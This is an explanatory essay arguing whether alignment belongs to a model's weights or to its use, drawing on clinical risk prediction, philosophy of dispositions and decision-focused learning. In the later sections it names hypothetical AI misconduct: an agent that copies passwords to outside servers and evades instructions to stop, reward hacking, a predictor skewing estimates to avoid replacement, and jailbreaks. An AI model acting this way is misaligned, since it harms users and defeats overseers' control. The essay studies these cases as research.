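# Does alignment belong to a trained model or to the use made of it?

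## Predictions, decisions and the two views of alignment

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as outputs that systematically steer decisions away from what developers and users intended, though other researchers define it differently. People sometimes call a trained model "aligned", as though alignment were a property of the model itself, and sometimes use the word for a product or a way of working that includes a model.

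On its own, a trained model only turns an input into a prediction. A person or another program then acts on that prediction. This raises the question of whether "aligned" can describe the model alone, or only the model together with the decision based on its prediction.

### The parts

A *predictor* is a learned function that maps an input to a forecast, a score or a probability over outputs. For example, a hospital's readmission predictor takes a patient's age, diagnosis and length of stay, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The *weights* are the learned numbers that determine which function the predictor computes. In a neural network, they are the strengths of the connections between nodes, and training adjusts them when the network makes mistakes.

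An AI model is only one part of the product people use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds an interface and other components. Under that definition, a company can rewrite every instruction its chatbot receives without changing the model. Sun and colleagues also cite a Chinese case over the app AlienChat, in which the court blamed the app's developers for obscene output, rather than the underlying model, because components outside the model had elicited it.

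The *scaffold* is everything a developer builds around a model in a product: instructions, memory, tools, interface and checks. The *decision rule*, such as "treat if the risk is above 10%", turns a prediction into an action. A *loss* is a number for how bad an action is given what happens, and it reflects what the decision-maker cares about. A *use* consists of the decision rule, the scaffold, the people affected and the purpose served.

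Developers choose whether to separate the predictor from the decision rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both prediction and decision-making among the tasks a model can perform. A developer could train a network to output "visit" or "no visit" directly, and its weights would then already reflect somebody's loss function.

### How a probability and a loss pick an action

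Write *p* for the probability that some event is coming. Write *L*(*a*, 1) for the loss from action *a* if it is coming, and *L*(*a*, 0) for the loss if it is not. The expected loss of the action is

*p* × *L*(*a*, 1) + (1 − *p*) × *L*(*a*, 0),

and the standard rule is to choose the action for which this is lowest. The predictor supplies *p*. It does not supply *L*.

Suppose a hospital discharges a patient, and a model estimates a 30% risk of readmission if nobody does anything further. A clinic can offer a home visit that costs 100. Assume that a readmission costs 1,000 and that the visit always prevents it. Without the visit, the expected loss is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. With the visit, the loss is always 100. The clinic should therefore offer the visit, which saves 200 on average. At a risk of *p*, the two options break even when 1,000 × *p* = 100, so the clinic should offer the visit whenever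 the risk is above 10%.

An insurer might use the same 30% prediction to decide whether to offer cover. It sells a policy for 250 that pays out 1,250 on readmission, so it breaks even at a readmission risk of 20% (250/1,250) and refuses anyone above that. It would expect to pay out 375 on this patient, so refusing saves it 125. The patient loses a policy worth 125 more than its price and has to carry the risk alone.

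| Use | Action | Loss if readmission is coming | Loss if it is not | Expected loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Offer the visit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clinic | Offer nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Insurer | Sell the policy | 1,000 | −250 | 125 |
| Insurer | Refuse cover | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both organisations load the same weights, feed in the same record and read off the same number. One use helps the patient and the other harms them. The forecast need not be wrong in either office, and a more accurate model would not remove the conflict: the clinic would waste fewer visits, and the insurer would get better at turning away the people who most need cover. (The two uses do not always pull apart. A patient at 15% gets both the visit and the policy.)

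The clinic's 10% threshold follows from a general formula. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) defines the best threshold as the harm of an unneeded intervention divided by the sum of that harm and the net benefit of a needed one. For the clinic, that is 100/(100 + 900). The formula assumes a calibrated predictor, one whose forecasts match frequencies, so that about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk would come back. The paper's example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. With the harm of a false alarm set at 5 and the benefit of catching a cancer at 80, the threshold is about 6%.

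"Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models" counts among its myths the idea that the threshold is part of the model. With a threshold of 6%, the ADNEX model flags 98% of the cancers and correctly clears 61% of the women without cancer. At 50%, those figures are 76% and 90%. The model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, therefore has no single value until someone picks a threshold. Measuring how well the model ranks patients by risk doesn't require a threshold.

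*Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* (Bayati, Braverman and colleagues, 2014) describes a risk model trained on 793 hospital visits and tested, with a separate cost calculation, on 379 more. A readmission cost $13,679 on average. The paper considers a follow-up programme that costs $1,300 and prevents 35% of readmissions, so the break-even risk is 1,300/(0.35 × 13,679), or about 27%. A patient with a 30% risk would get the programme. If the programme cost $1,800, the break-even risk would be about 38%, and the same patient with the same score would not get it. By the paper's projection, giving the $1,300 programme to everybody would have added 3.2% to readmission costs, while choosing patients by risk would have saved 3.8%.

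Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption that an intervention works equally well for everyone. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, built a readmission model for a Taiwanese hospital that ranked patients well overall. But a single indicator, for planned admissions or discharges, accounted for 62.5% of the model's feature importance, and 74% of the validation episodes with that label had a return within 30 days. Some of those returns were probably appointments, which a home visit isn't meant to prevent. An accurate high score therefore doesn't necessarily identify a patient whom a visit would help, which is why Po and colleagues offer their risk tiers for planning nurses' workload and not as thresholds for treatment.

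How well a model ranks patients also depends on which patients it ranks. In the same study, among patients discharged home, the model scored a patient who returned above one who did not about 83% of the time. Among patients discharged to a care facility, it did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Language models as predictors

A language model predicts text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first stage of training, in which the network receives the start of a document and learns to predict what comes next. At each step, it outputs a probability for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might put 90% on "Canberra" and 6% on "Sydney".

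To turn those probabilities into a sentence, software has to pick a token, add it to the text and run the model again. This step, called sampling, is a simple decision rule. If the software always takes the most probable token, the reader sees "Canberra" every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, about one reader in seventeen sees "Sydney", even though the model's weights are the same.

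Instructions act through the model's input. A developer can turn a text predictor into an assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue, with enough context to make helpful replies probable, and sampling a continuation of the assistant's part. Instructions can also specify a loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests state their scoring rule explicitly: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right. At *t* = 0.5, a mistake loses 1 point and answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At *t* = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points and answering averages 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so "I don't know" is the better output. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty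 would ideally reflect real harm, but that this depends on the problem, the application and its users.

A written instruction to follow such a rule works only to the extent that the model's weights respond to it, which experiments can test. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave several models 1,000 four-option questions and told them to answer if their confidence was above a stated threshold and otherwise to output a 5, which meant asking for help. The wording used for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which asked for help on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that.

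Software can act on a model's text by running the tools it requests. In an example from the programmer Simon Willison, the model outputs a line of text that requests the weather in San Francisco. The surrounding software finds the request, runs it, and pastes the result into the model's next input. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a coding agent that can repeat this loop many times in one turn. According to course slides from UT Austin on another coding agent, Claude Fable 5 is the model, Claude Code is the software around it, and nothing on disk changes until Claude Code runs the tool.

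The comparison with a readmission score holds only partly, because after the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights again so that the assistant's replies better match their preferences. The probability of a token then reflects those preferences as well as an estimate of how some document would continue. Part of the loss is now built into the weights, and much of the disagreement about alignment starts from this change.

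### The two views

The *use view* holds that alignment is a property of a use. In its strong form, the phrase "aligned weights" is meaningless, much as "the sensitivity of the model" is meaningless until someone picks a threshold. In its weak form, weights have properties worth knowing, but facts about weights are never enough to determine whether a use is aligned.

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) defend something close to the weak form. They treat behaviour as a function of the weights, the scaffold and the context of deployment. They give the example of two clinical products with identical weights. When asked about a drug interaction, one returns the model's first reply. The other has a scaffold that makes the model collect the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends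 anything. No test of the weights alone can distinguish the two products. Vishwarupe and colleagues still accept that such tests are useful for what they measure.

The *model view* holds that a model can itself be aligned or misaligned, because its weights encode aims or tendencies that show across uses. In Marks and colleagues' version for chatbots, training shapes a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. They cite experiments in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, led it to express hostile aims in conversations unrelated to code.

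The model view contradicts the strong use view but not the weak one. Bengio and colleagues seem to accept both the model view and the weak use view in the paper on honest predictors. They seek guarantees against misalignment that arises inside the predictor, and state that these do not cover people who deploy an honest predictor to do harm. The weak use view also allows problems to be fixed in the weights, which is sometimes the right place to fix them, as *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues.

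The strong use view would lose support if a tendency appeared under many scaffolds and for many purposes, and went away when only the weights changed. It would gain support if supposed traits of models kept vanishing or reversing under ordinary changes of instruction. The weak form allows no exceptions, so it would be false if even one set of weights were aligned in every use anyone could build, or misaligned in every one. Pairs like the clinic and the insurer support the weak form.

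Evidence for the model view has to distinguish a tendency from a mistake. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, which suggests looking for coordinated errors. A readmission score that is too low on one ward is a mistake, but a mistake would be a much harder explanation to accept if the score were too low wherever a higher number would lead the hospital to replace the model. The model view would be weaker if such coordinated errors never appeared, or appeared only under one unusual scaffold. The clinic and insurer examples cannot test the view, because nobody supposes that a readmission score has aims.

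## What the word "aligned" can apply to

The argument for the use view fits into five premises:

1. Weights fix only a function from inputs to outputs.
2. Benefit and harm come from actions, not from outputs.
3. Which action follows from an output depends on the decision rule, the scaffold and the context.
4. The same weights can therefore sit inside an aligned system and a misaligned one.
5. If a thing has a property in one setting and lacks it in another, without changing itself, then the property does not belong to that thing.

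The conclusion is that alignment does not belong to weights. People who argue this way tend to leave premise 5 unstated, but without premise 5 the other four support only the weak use view, that facts about weights never settle whether a use is aligned.

Some writers on alignment call "aligned model" a type error. In programming, a type error is applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a name. On this account, alignment is a property of agents or of whole systems. A developer can put a language model in a trivial system that returns one token, in a chatbot, or in a loop that plans and browses the web, and what the system can do depends on the rest of the system as well as the model. Calling the model aligned therefore assumes either that every system with an aligned model inside it will be aligned, or that nobody will build anything beyond the trivial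 system. Hobbyists disproved the second assumption in 2023, when they ran GPT-4 in autonomous loops such as Auto-GPT.

The type-error claim usually comes with an exception. A large enough model might contain something that pursues its own goals, and then even a single output could be dangerous. This exception is a bigger concession than it seems, because the model view is mostly about this possibility.

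### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true, but the word "only" understates how much a function can determine. A language model's function covers every text anyone could feed it, including instructions, tool results and reports that a plan has failed. Once a developer has chosen a scaffold, that function determines how the product responds to any input, apart from randomness in sampling. A function that returned a password-stealing command whenever passwords were within reach would still be only a function, so premise 1 is compatible with weights that encode a tendency to do harm.

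Misuse is the best support for premise 2, that harm comes from actions. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that people have to specify a context before they can ask a meaningful question about safety. They point out that a phishing email is just an email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the scammer never shows to the model, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails. Similarly, a propagandist can create disinformation by asking a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and adding misleading context afterwards.

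Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 requests for an urgent-deadline email comes from a scammer, that each scam email does 200 units of harm, and that each refusal does 1 unit of harm to an honest user. Over 1,000 requests, refusing everybody prevents 200 units of harm and causes 999. The model can't refuse only the scammer, because the scammer and the honest users send the same text, but a provider can do better by watching an account over hundreds of requests. That is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, in places such as email scanners.

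They do allow exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them in every use. The essay originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as well. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to tell whether the subject agreed. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is a reasonable trade, because it costs honest users much less than a refusal to write emails. (If 1 in 10 such requests lacked consent and the other invented numbers stayed the same, refusing everybody would prevent 20,000 units of harm and cost 900.)

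Premise 2 is weaker for agents than for email drafts. When a scaffold runs every command that a model outputs, the model's weights in effect serve as the decision rule. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task. They do not discuss models with harmful aims of their own.

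The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, in *Jural Networks*, replied in May 2024 that AI safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that changing the model is sometimes the best way to improve safety. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree that aligning models is useful, and O'Keefe agrees that some fixes belong in the system or the context. But O'Keefe's point is about where to make a repair, and the best place for a repair need not be the thing that has the fault. If a key does not fit a lock, a locksmith can file the key or change the lock, but either way the misfit is between the two.

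For premise 3, Vishwarupe and colleagues supply a formula for deployed behaviour:

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*),

where *M* is the weights, *S* is the scaffold and *C* is the deployment context, meaning the users, the task and the oversight. Their two clinical products behave differently only because of *S*, so someone who knows only *M* can't work out *B*, unless *S* and *C* are constant or make no difference.

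As an argument about evidence, this seems right to the extent that *f* really varies with *S* and *C*. Someone who knows only *x* can't usually work out *x* × *y*, but can if *x* is 0. In the same way, behaviour might vary a great deal with the scaffold for one set of weights and hardly at all for another. Weights filled with random numbers produce gibberish in a clinic, a law firm and a call centre alike. Algebra can't tell anyone whether a trained model has some tendency that is equally indifferent to its surroundings, so that has to be a matter for experiment. (In Vishwarupe and colleagues' own tests, the same scaffold transformed one model's answers and left another's unchanged.)

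Vishwarupe and colleagues ask researchers to tie each claim about alignment to the level at which they collected the evidence: the model, its responses to fixed inputs, its interactions with users, or the deployed system. They use "model-level alignment" for properties that training induces, so they evidently consider the phrase meaningful.

The clinic and insurer examples establish premise 4 for one predictor. It also holds for every other set of weights, for the somewhat trivial reason that whoever builds the scaffold decides what the system does with the model's output. If a model always identifies the better of two treatments, a scaffold that orders the other one still makes a harmful system. A model with terrible aims can likewise be part of a harmless system if all it can do is label photographs. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that can only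 output "hot dog" or "not hot dog". Its mistakes injure nobody, however clever the model inside it is.

These constructions establish the weak use view, but we can learn much less from them about how people actually use models, because few companies will pay for a medical model and then do the opposite of what it recommends.

### Keys, locks and packed glass

That leaves premise 5, that a property which comes and goes with the setting cannot belong to the thing. Philosophers have argued about this for decades in their work on dispositions, which are tendencies to do something under certain conditions. The standard example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it.

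The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker considered a key's disposition to open his front door. If somebody replaces the lock, the key loses that disposition, although nobody has touched the key. Some philosophers reply that the key only had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps. Jennifer McKitrick rejects this reply and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that many dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. Her examples include weight, visibility and vulnerability. A city can become more vulnerable because its neighbour has bought missiles.

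*Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park 2017) defends the opposite view, partly on the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions in a world containing nothing else. Park counts David Lewis on the same side. Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. This principle helps the use view. The clinic's and the insurer's copies of the readmission weights are exact duplicates, so they have the same dispositions. If "aligned" describes only one copy, it cannot name a disposition of the weights.

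Even so, the strong use view fails whichever side is right. If McKitrick is right, premise 5 is false, and "aligned in the clinic" can be a property of the weights, just as "opens Shoemaker's door" is a property of the key. If Park and Lewis are right, a more careful description, such as "gives accurate risks for patients like these", is still true of the weights in both offices. In either case, something about the key's shape explains why it opens the door and another key does not. Philosophers call that feature the causal basis of the disposition, and for a model the obvious place to look for it is the weights.

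A claim that a model's weights are aligned needs to specify a class of uses, just as a description of a key needs to specify the make of lock it opens. A buyer learns very little from hearing only that a key "opens doors".

Dispositions are harder to attribute when the surroundings hide them. A glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck. The usual view is that the glass is still fragile and the packing masks its fragility. Other philosophers say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. A filter that blocks a model's harmful commands works like the packing. The choice between the two descriptions hardly matters to an engineer, because both predict trouble when somebody removes the filter.

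An object's surroundings can also make it seem to have a disposition it lacks. Lewis imagined a man who hates styrofoam and tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears the noise it makes when struck. The dish breaks when struck, but it isn't fragile. A model that drafts a phishing email is like the dish, because the scammer does the part that causes the damage. Harmful use is therefore weak evidence that the weights have a harmful tendency, and a harmless record is weak evidence that they lack one if the model ran behind a good filter.

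A workable rule is that a tendency belongs to the weights, relative to a stated range of uses, if some feature of the weights helps to cause the behaviour throughout that range. The rule adapts Lewis's (1997) definition of a disposition, which requires that some intrinsic property of the thing, if the thing keeps it for long enough, helps to cause the response. *Finkish Dispositions* also discusses dispositions that come in pairs, where two things produce a response together, and a model and its scaffold fit this description well. The rule doesn't require the weights to produce the behaviour alone, which they never do.

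### Whether weights can try

One well-known definition of alignment seems not to mention how an AI is used. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment".

The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples because she wrongly believes her employer prefers them to oranges is still aligned with him. She needs better information, but it wouldn't make her more aligned.

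Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "intention" means for an AI system. He argues that a system need not intend whatever its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are trying to maximise it.

A file of weights on a disk does nothing, so it isn't trying to do anything. Software has to feed in an input and pick an output, and in most cases it also has to feed the results back in. Trying therefore needs at least a minimal scaffold, and when AXRP asked Christiano what alignment was, he spoke of a "system" that tries. But a tennis player can be competitive even while she is asleep and not trying to win. In roughly the same sense, weights might have a tendency to try for certain things, which shows when somebody runs them.

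The next problem is to work out which part of a running system an aim comes from. A system's response to obstacles shows what it is trying to do. If it is trying to book a flight, it will look for another one when the first is full. If an engineer replaces the instruction about flights with one about invoices, and the system stops looking for flights, the aim came from the scaffold. If the system keeps pursuing an outcome nobody asked for under many different instructions, and stops only when the engineer swaps the weights, the aim came from the weights.

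When an ordinary assistant books a flight, the goal usually comes from the user, while the readiness to take on users' goals comes from training. That readiness is probably the best candidate for something in the model's weights that deserves to be called "alignment". It also makes the model useful to anyone who can write an instruction, including scammers.

Christiano's definition has a further difficulty, because a mistake about what someone wants can be hard to distinguish from a different aim. Suppose a system studies its user's behaviour, infers a completely wrong goal and pursues it with great skill. By its own estimate it is doing what the user wants, but the result may be as bad for the user as if it had never been trying to. Good intentions in the weights therefore cannot by themselves make a use safe. The definition does at least separate faults that more information would fix from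 faults that more information would make worse, which the use view alone does not do.

### With whom, in which decision, how robustly

People who disagree about whether a model is aligned are often answering different questions, such as whom it is aligned with, which decisions it gets right, or how much could change before it stopped behaving well.

Christiano's definition does not specify whose wants count. Someone has to specify this, because the insurer's use of the readmission score does exactly what the insurer wants and works against the patient. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, call "alignment" an empty signifier, a term that different parties fill with their own goals. They propose that developers state whether they are aligning a model for a single user, a small group, a community or everyone. Their example is an imaginary mental-health counselling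 system for the United States and China. The American version offers individual therapy in a private setting. The Chinese version favours family and community solutions, and relatives may need access to what it writes. The contrast between the countries is crude, but a system that shared its notes with relatives could suit the Chinese design and breach a client's privacy under the American one.

Fixing the audience does not settle what the model should do in a particular case. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" often don't settle it either. The paper draws on earlier work by Buyl and colleagues, who examined preference data, the records of which of two replies an annotator judged better. In some cases all the stated principles favoured the same reply. In a large share they conflicted or favoured neither, so the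 annotator had to use discretion. A model trained on such labels has learned from many decisions that nobody wrote down, and their influence is visible only in its behaviour.

Razeghi concludes that a benchmark of prewritten replies can miss failures in the replies a model would write itself. Razeghi bounds the possible gap in average loss using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of replies. Suppose a model asks a clarifying question 40% of the time, but the benchmark contains none. The distance is then at least 0.4. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, the benchmark's average could be wrong by 0.4, for instance if every clarifying question were a serious failure and every other reply were fine. A developer could therefore report an excellent score in good faith and still know little about the decisions that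 matter in deployment.

Robustness is how far good behaviour persists when something changes, whether the wording of a request, the scaffold or the weights. A claim of robustness therefore has to specify which changes it covers. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, from misuse that breaks no rule. They think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks. A model that nobody could jailbreak would still write the scammer's email, because its input doesn't include the facts that make the email harmful.

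### A text predictor, a chess engine and a hostile agent

The use view best fits a next-token predictor that has only been through the first stage of training. Given the opening of a doctor's careful letter or of a scam, it writes a plausible continuation. Nothing in this behaviour looks like pursuing the same outcome as circumstances change, so by Christiano's definition the predictor is neither aligned nor misaligned with anybody. The complaint about a type error seems fair here, but it would not be if the predictor made the coordinated errors that Bengio and colleagues want to rule out.

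A chess engine is a harder case, because it does seem to try to win, whatever its opponent does. Suppose the engine combines a network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position, with a rule that plays the move leading to the highest estimate. If three moves have estimates of 80%, 50% and 15%, this rule plays the first. A rule that picks the lowest estimate plays the third, and the engine now tries to lose. A rule that picks the estimate closest to 50% plays the second and keeps the game level, which a parent teaching a child might well prefer. All three engines use the same weights. The network supplies knowledge of chess, and the aim comes from one line of code outside it.

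Developers could instead train a network to output winning moves directly, and the weights would then encode much of the aim. The engine still wouldn't be aligned with its owner in Christiano's sense, because it would try to win regardless of what anyone wanted. It would keep beating the child badly whether or not the parent wanted it to. It suits a tournament player because the player happens to want a win.

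Suppose that training has produced an agent that copies passwords to an outside server whenever its tools allow, whether it is used as a coding assistant, a travel agent or a hospital scheduler. It ignores instructions to stop, and when one route is closed it finds another. (Whether real training produces tendencies that carry across uses like this is a matter for experiments that change the weights.) The strong use view fails on this case. Its defender can call each of the three products misaligned, but if "misaligned weights" means nothing, the defender can't say what the products have in common, or why they can all be fixed by changing the weights but not by changing the instructions. An engineer who had to fix them would need that phrase or another with the same meaning.

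The weak form still holds, because even these weights are harmless in a system that can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog". A security team might also want the agent to steal fake passwords on a sealed network, to test whether the team's alarms go off.

The agent example also shows that it is harder to justify calling weights aligned than calling them misaligned. To call them misaligned, a developer has to find a harmful tendency that persists across the uses people are likely to build. To call them aligned without qualification, the developer would have to rule out harm even in uses built by people who want to cause it. Training can't do that if the model still performs ordinary tasks, such as writing emails, that those people can use for harm.

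## Training a predictor for one decision and using it for another

The clinic and the insurer use the same readmission score differently because they want different things. But a predictor can also fail in a second use when nobody's interests have changed. A delivery company wants cheap routes in both the morning and the evening, yet a model that plans its morning route almost perfectly may plan its evening route badly. The risk is greatest when the developer trained the model specifically for the first decision, a practice researchers call *decision-focused learning*.

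### Scoring the decision instead of the prediction

Developers usually train a predictor to output numbers close to what actually happened, and only afterwards connect it to software that makes decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, bring the decision into training, in three steps:

1. The predictor turns features, such as the weather and the time of day, into a list of estimated costs *ĉ*, such as the travel time on each street of a city.
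2. An optimisation program finds *w*\*(*ĉ*), the decision that would be cheapest if those estimates were right.
3. Training compares that decision with the best one under the true costs *c*, using the loss

*c* · *w*\*(*ĉ*) − *c* · *w*\*(*c*).

The dot stands for adding up the travel times of the streets on a route. The first term is the actual travel time of the chosen route, and the second is that of the best route. Elmachtoub and Grigas call the difference the SPO loss, after the title of their paper. It is a form of regret that compares the chosen route with the one somebody who knew the true travel times would have chosen. If the chosen route took 34 minutes and the best one would have taken 30, the loss is 4. If the chosen route was the best one, the loss is 0, even if the model predicted that it would take three hours.

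*Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial by Liu (2026), shows why this matters with a driver who chooses between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature *x*, such as travel conditions. The true relationship between *x* and that cost is a curve, but the developer fits a straight line. The line with the smallest squared error leads the driver to take the fixed-cost route whenever *x* is below 4, although the right switching point is around 1. A second line fits the data much worse, but it crosses a cost of 1 in the right place and so leads to nearly the best decisions.

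Five invented journeys reproduce the effect:

| *x* | True cost of the variable route | Best-fitting line (4 − 0.6*x*) | Resulting choice | Worse-fitting line (1.5 − 0.4*x*) | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | Fixed | 1.5 | Fixed |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | Fixed (wrong) | 0.7 | Variable |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Fixed (wrong) | −0.1 | Variable |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Variable | −0.9 | Variable |
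| 8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | Variable | −1.7 | Variable |

The squared errors add up to 10 for the first line and about 26 for the second. But choosing by the first line wastes 0.2 on one journey and 0.4 on another, while choosing by the second wastes nothing. The very expensive journey at *x* = 0 pulls the first, best-fitting line up so far that it overstates the cost of the next two journeys.

Many lines besides the second would have produced the same five choices, including some with far larger errors. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out the same thing in an example with two roads and 20 data points, where the model fits one line to the cost of each road. Any pair of lines that cross between *x* = 0.8 and *x* = 0.9 has an SPO loss of zero, whether or not its values are realistic, and the pair they plot looks nothing like the data. They suggest mixing in some ordinary squared error to avoid such odd-looking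 lines.

### Why training needs a substitute loss

Training usually computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work with the SPO loss because, as a function of the prediction, the loss is flat except for occasional jumps, so its slope is almost always zero. In the table, if the best-fitting line had predicted 2.7 at *x* = 2 instead of 2.8, the driver would still have taken the fixed route and wasted 0.2. The loss stays at 0.2 until the prediction drops below 1, then jumps to 0.

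Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute, which they call SPO+:

max over *w* of [(*c* − 2*ĉ*) · *w*] + 2*ĉ* · *w*\*(*c*) − *c* · *w*\*(*c*),

where *w* ranges over all the permitted decisions. SPO+ is never smaller than the SPO loss, so a model that gets it down to 0 has no regret on the training data. It is also convex in the prediction, which means that it has no false bottoms where training could get stuck short of the best value.

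A one-dimensional case from Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning*, makes the formula easier to follow. The decision *w* is a number between −1/2 and 1/2, and its cost is *c* × *w*. We can picture a firm that may buy or sell up to half a megawatt-hour of electricity at a price *c*, with negative values of *w* for sales. If the price is positive, the firm should sell as much as it can. (Electricity prices do sometimes go negative, and then it should buy.)

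Suppose the true price is 2. Any positive prediction leads the firm to sell, so the SPO loss is 0. Any negative prediction leads it to buy, which costs 1 when selling would have earned 1, so the SPO loss is 2. For a positive price, SPO+ simplifies to *c* − 2*ĉ* when the prediction is below *c*/2, and to 0 otherwise. The SPO+ loss is therefore 4 for a prediction of −1, 2 for a prediction of 0, and 1 for a prediction of 0.5. Training can follow that slope until the prediction reaches 1, where the loss is 0.

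Liu and Grigas (2021) prove in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* that, under certain conditions, a predictor whose average SPO+ loss is close to the lowest possible also has an average SPO loss close to the lowest possible. This guarantee covers only the decision that the developer used in training.

### When an accurate prediction is enough

The best-fitting line led to bad decisions because no straight line could follow the curve. Accuracy and good decisions no longer conflict if the predictor can output the true average cost for each value of *x*, called the *conditional mean*.

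Suppose costs are linear, meaning that the cost of a decision *w* is a weighted sum, *c* · *w*, of the predicted quantities *c*. The decision's average cost is then *w* multiplied by the average of *c*, so an optimisation program given the true averages finds the decision with the lowest average cost. This holds whichever decisions are available. The same averages work for a trip across town, a trip back, or a choice between driving and paying a courier, provided that the planner knows what the options are.

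An approximately correct average is also useful. One of the bounds Liu sets out implies that the average loss from using an estimate instead of the true average is at most the size of the error multiplied by the distance between the two most different options. For the electricity firm that distance is 1, so an estimate that is wrong by 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the average loss. But a prediction can have no regret and still be wrong by any amount.

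For small errors, the bound usually overstates the extra regret. In *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026) start from the fact that an error changes the decision only if the true average is close to a boundary where the best decision switches. An error of size *ε* can do this only in cases within roughly *ε* of a boundary, where it adds regret of roughly *ε*. If the averages are spread smoothly, the extra regret overall is therefore proportional to *ε*², so halving the error cuts it to about a quarter. In their simulations with three sets of options, the exponent on *ε* was between 1.98 and 2.02.

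The available options determine where these boundaries are. Changing the options moves the boundaries, so an error that was harmless before may now be next to one.

According to Liu, decision-focused training can do better than ordinary training for accurate averages when the type of model is too simple to represent the truth, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The model has to be wrong somewhere, and decision-focused training moves the errors to places where they don't affect the decision. When the model can represent the truth, it tends to learn more from the same data through ordinary training, because the SPO loss discards most of the information in each example.

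### A decision that needs something other than the average

The standard example of a nonlinear cost is the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. Suppose each unit costs the shop 3, each sale it misses because it runs out costs it 10, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The average demand is 50. If the shop orders 50, it pays 150 for stock and loses 125 on average in missed sales, for a total of 275. If it orders 70, it pays 210 and loses 45 on average, for a total of 255.

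The best order is 70 units. If each unit costs *k* and each missed sale costs *p*, the shop should order the quantity that demand stays below with probability (*p* − *k*)/*p*. Here that probability is 70%, so the quantity is called the 70% quantile of demand. A missed sale costs much more than a spare unit, so the shop should order more than it expects to sell.

Now suppose that the supplier raises the price to 8, while demand stays the same. The shop should now order only the 20% quantile, which is 20 units:

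| Order | Total cost when a unit costs 3 | Total cost when a unit costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | 480 |
| 50 (the average) | 275 | 525 |
| 70 | 255 | 605 |

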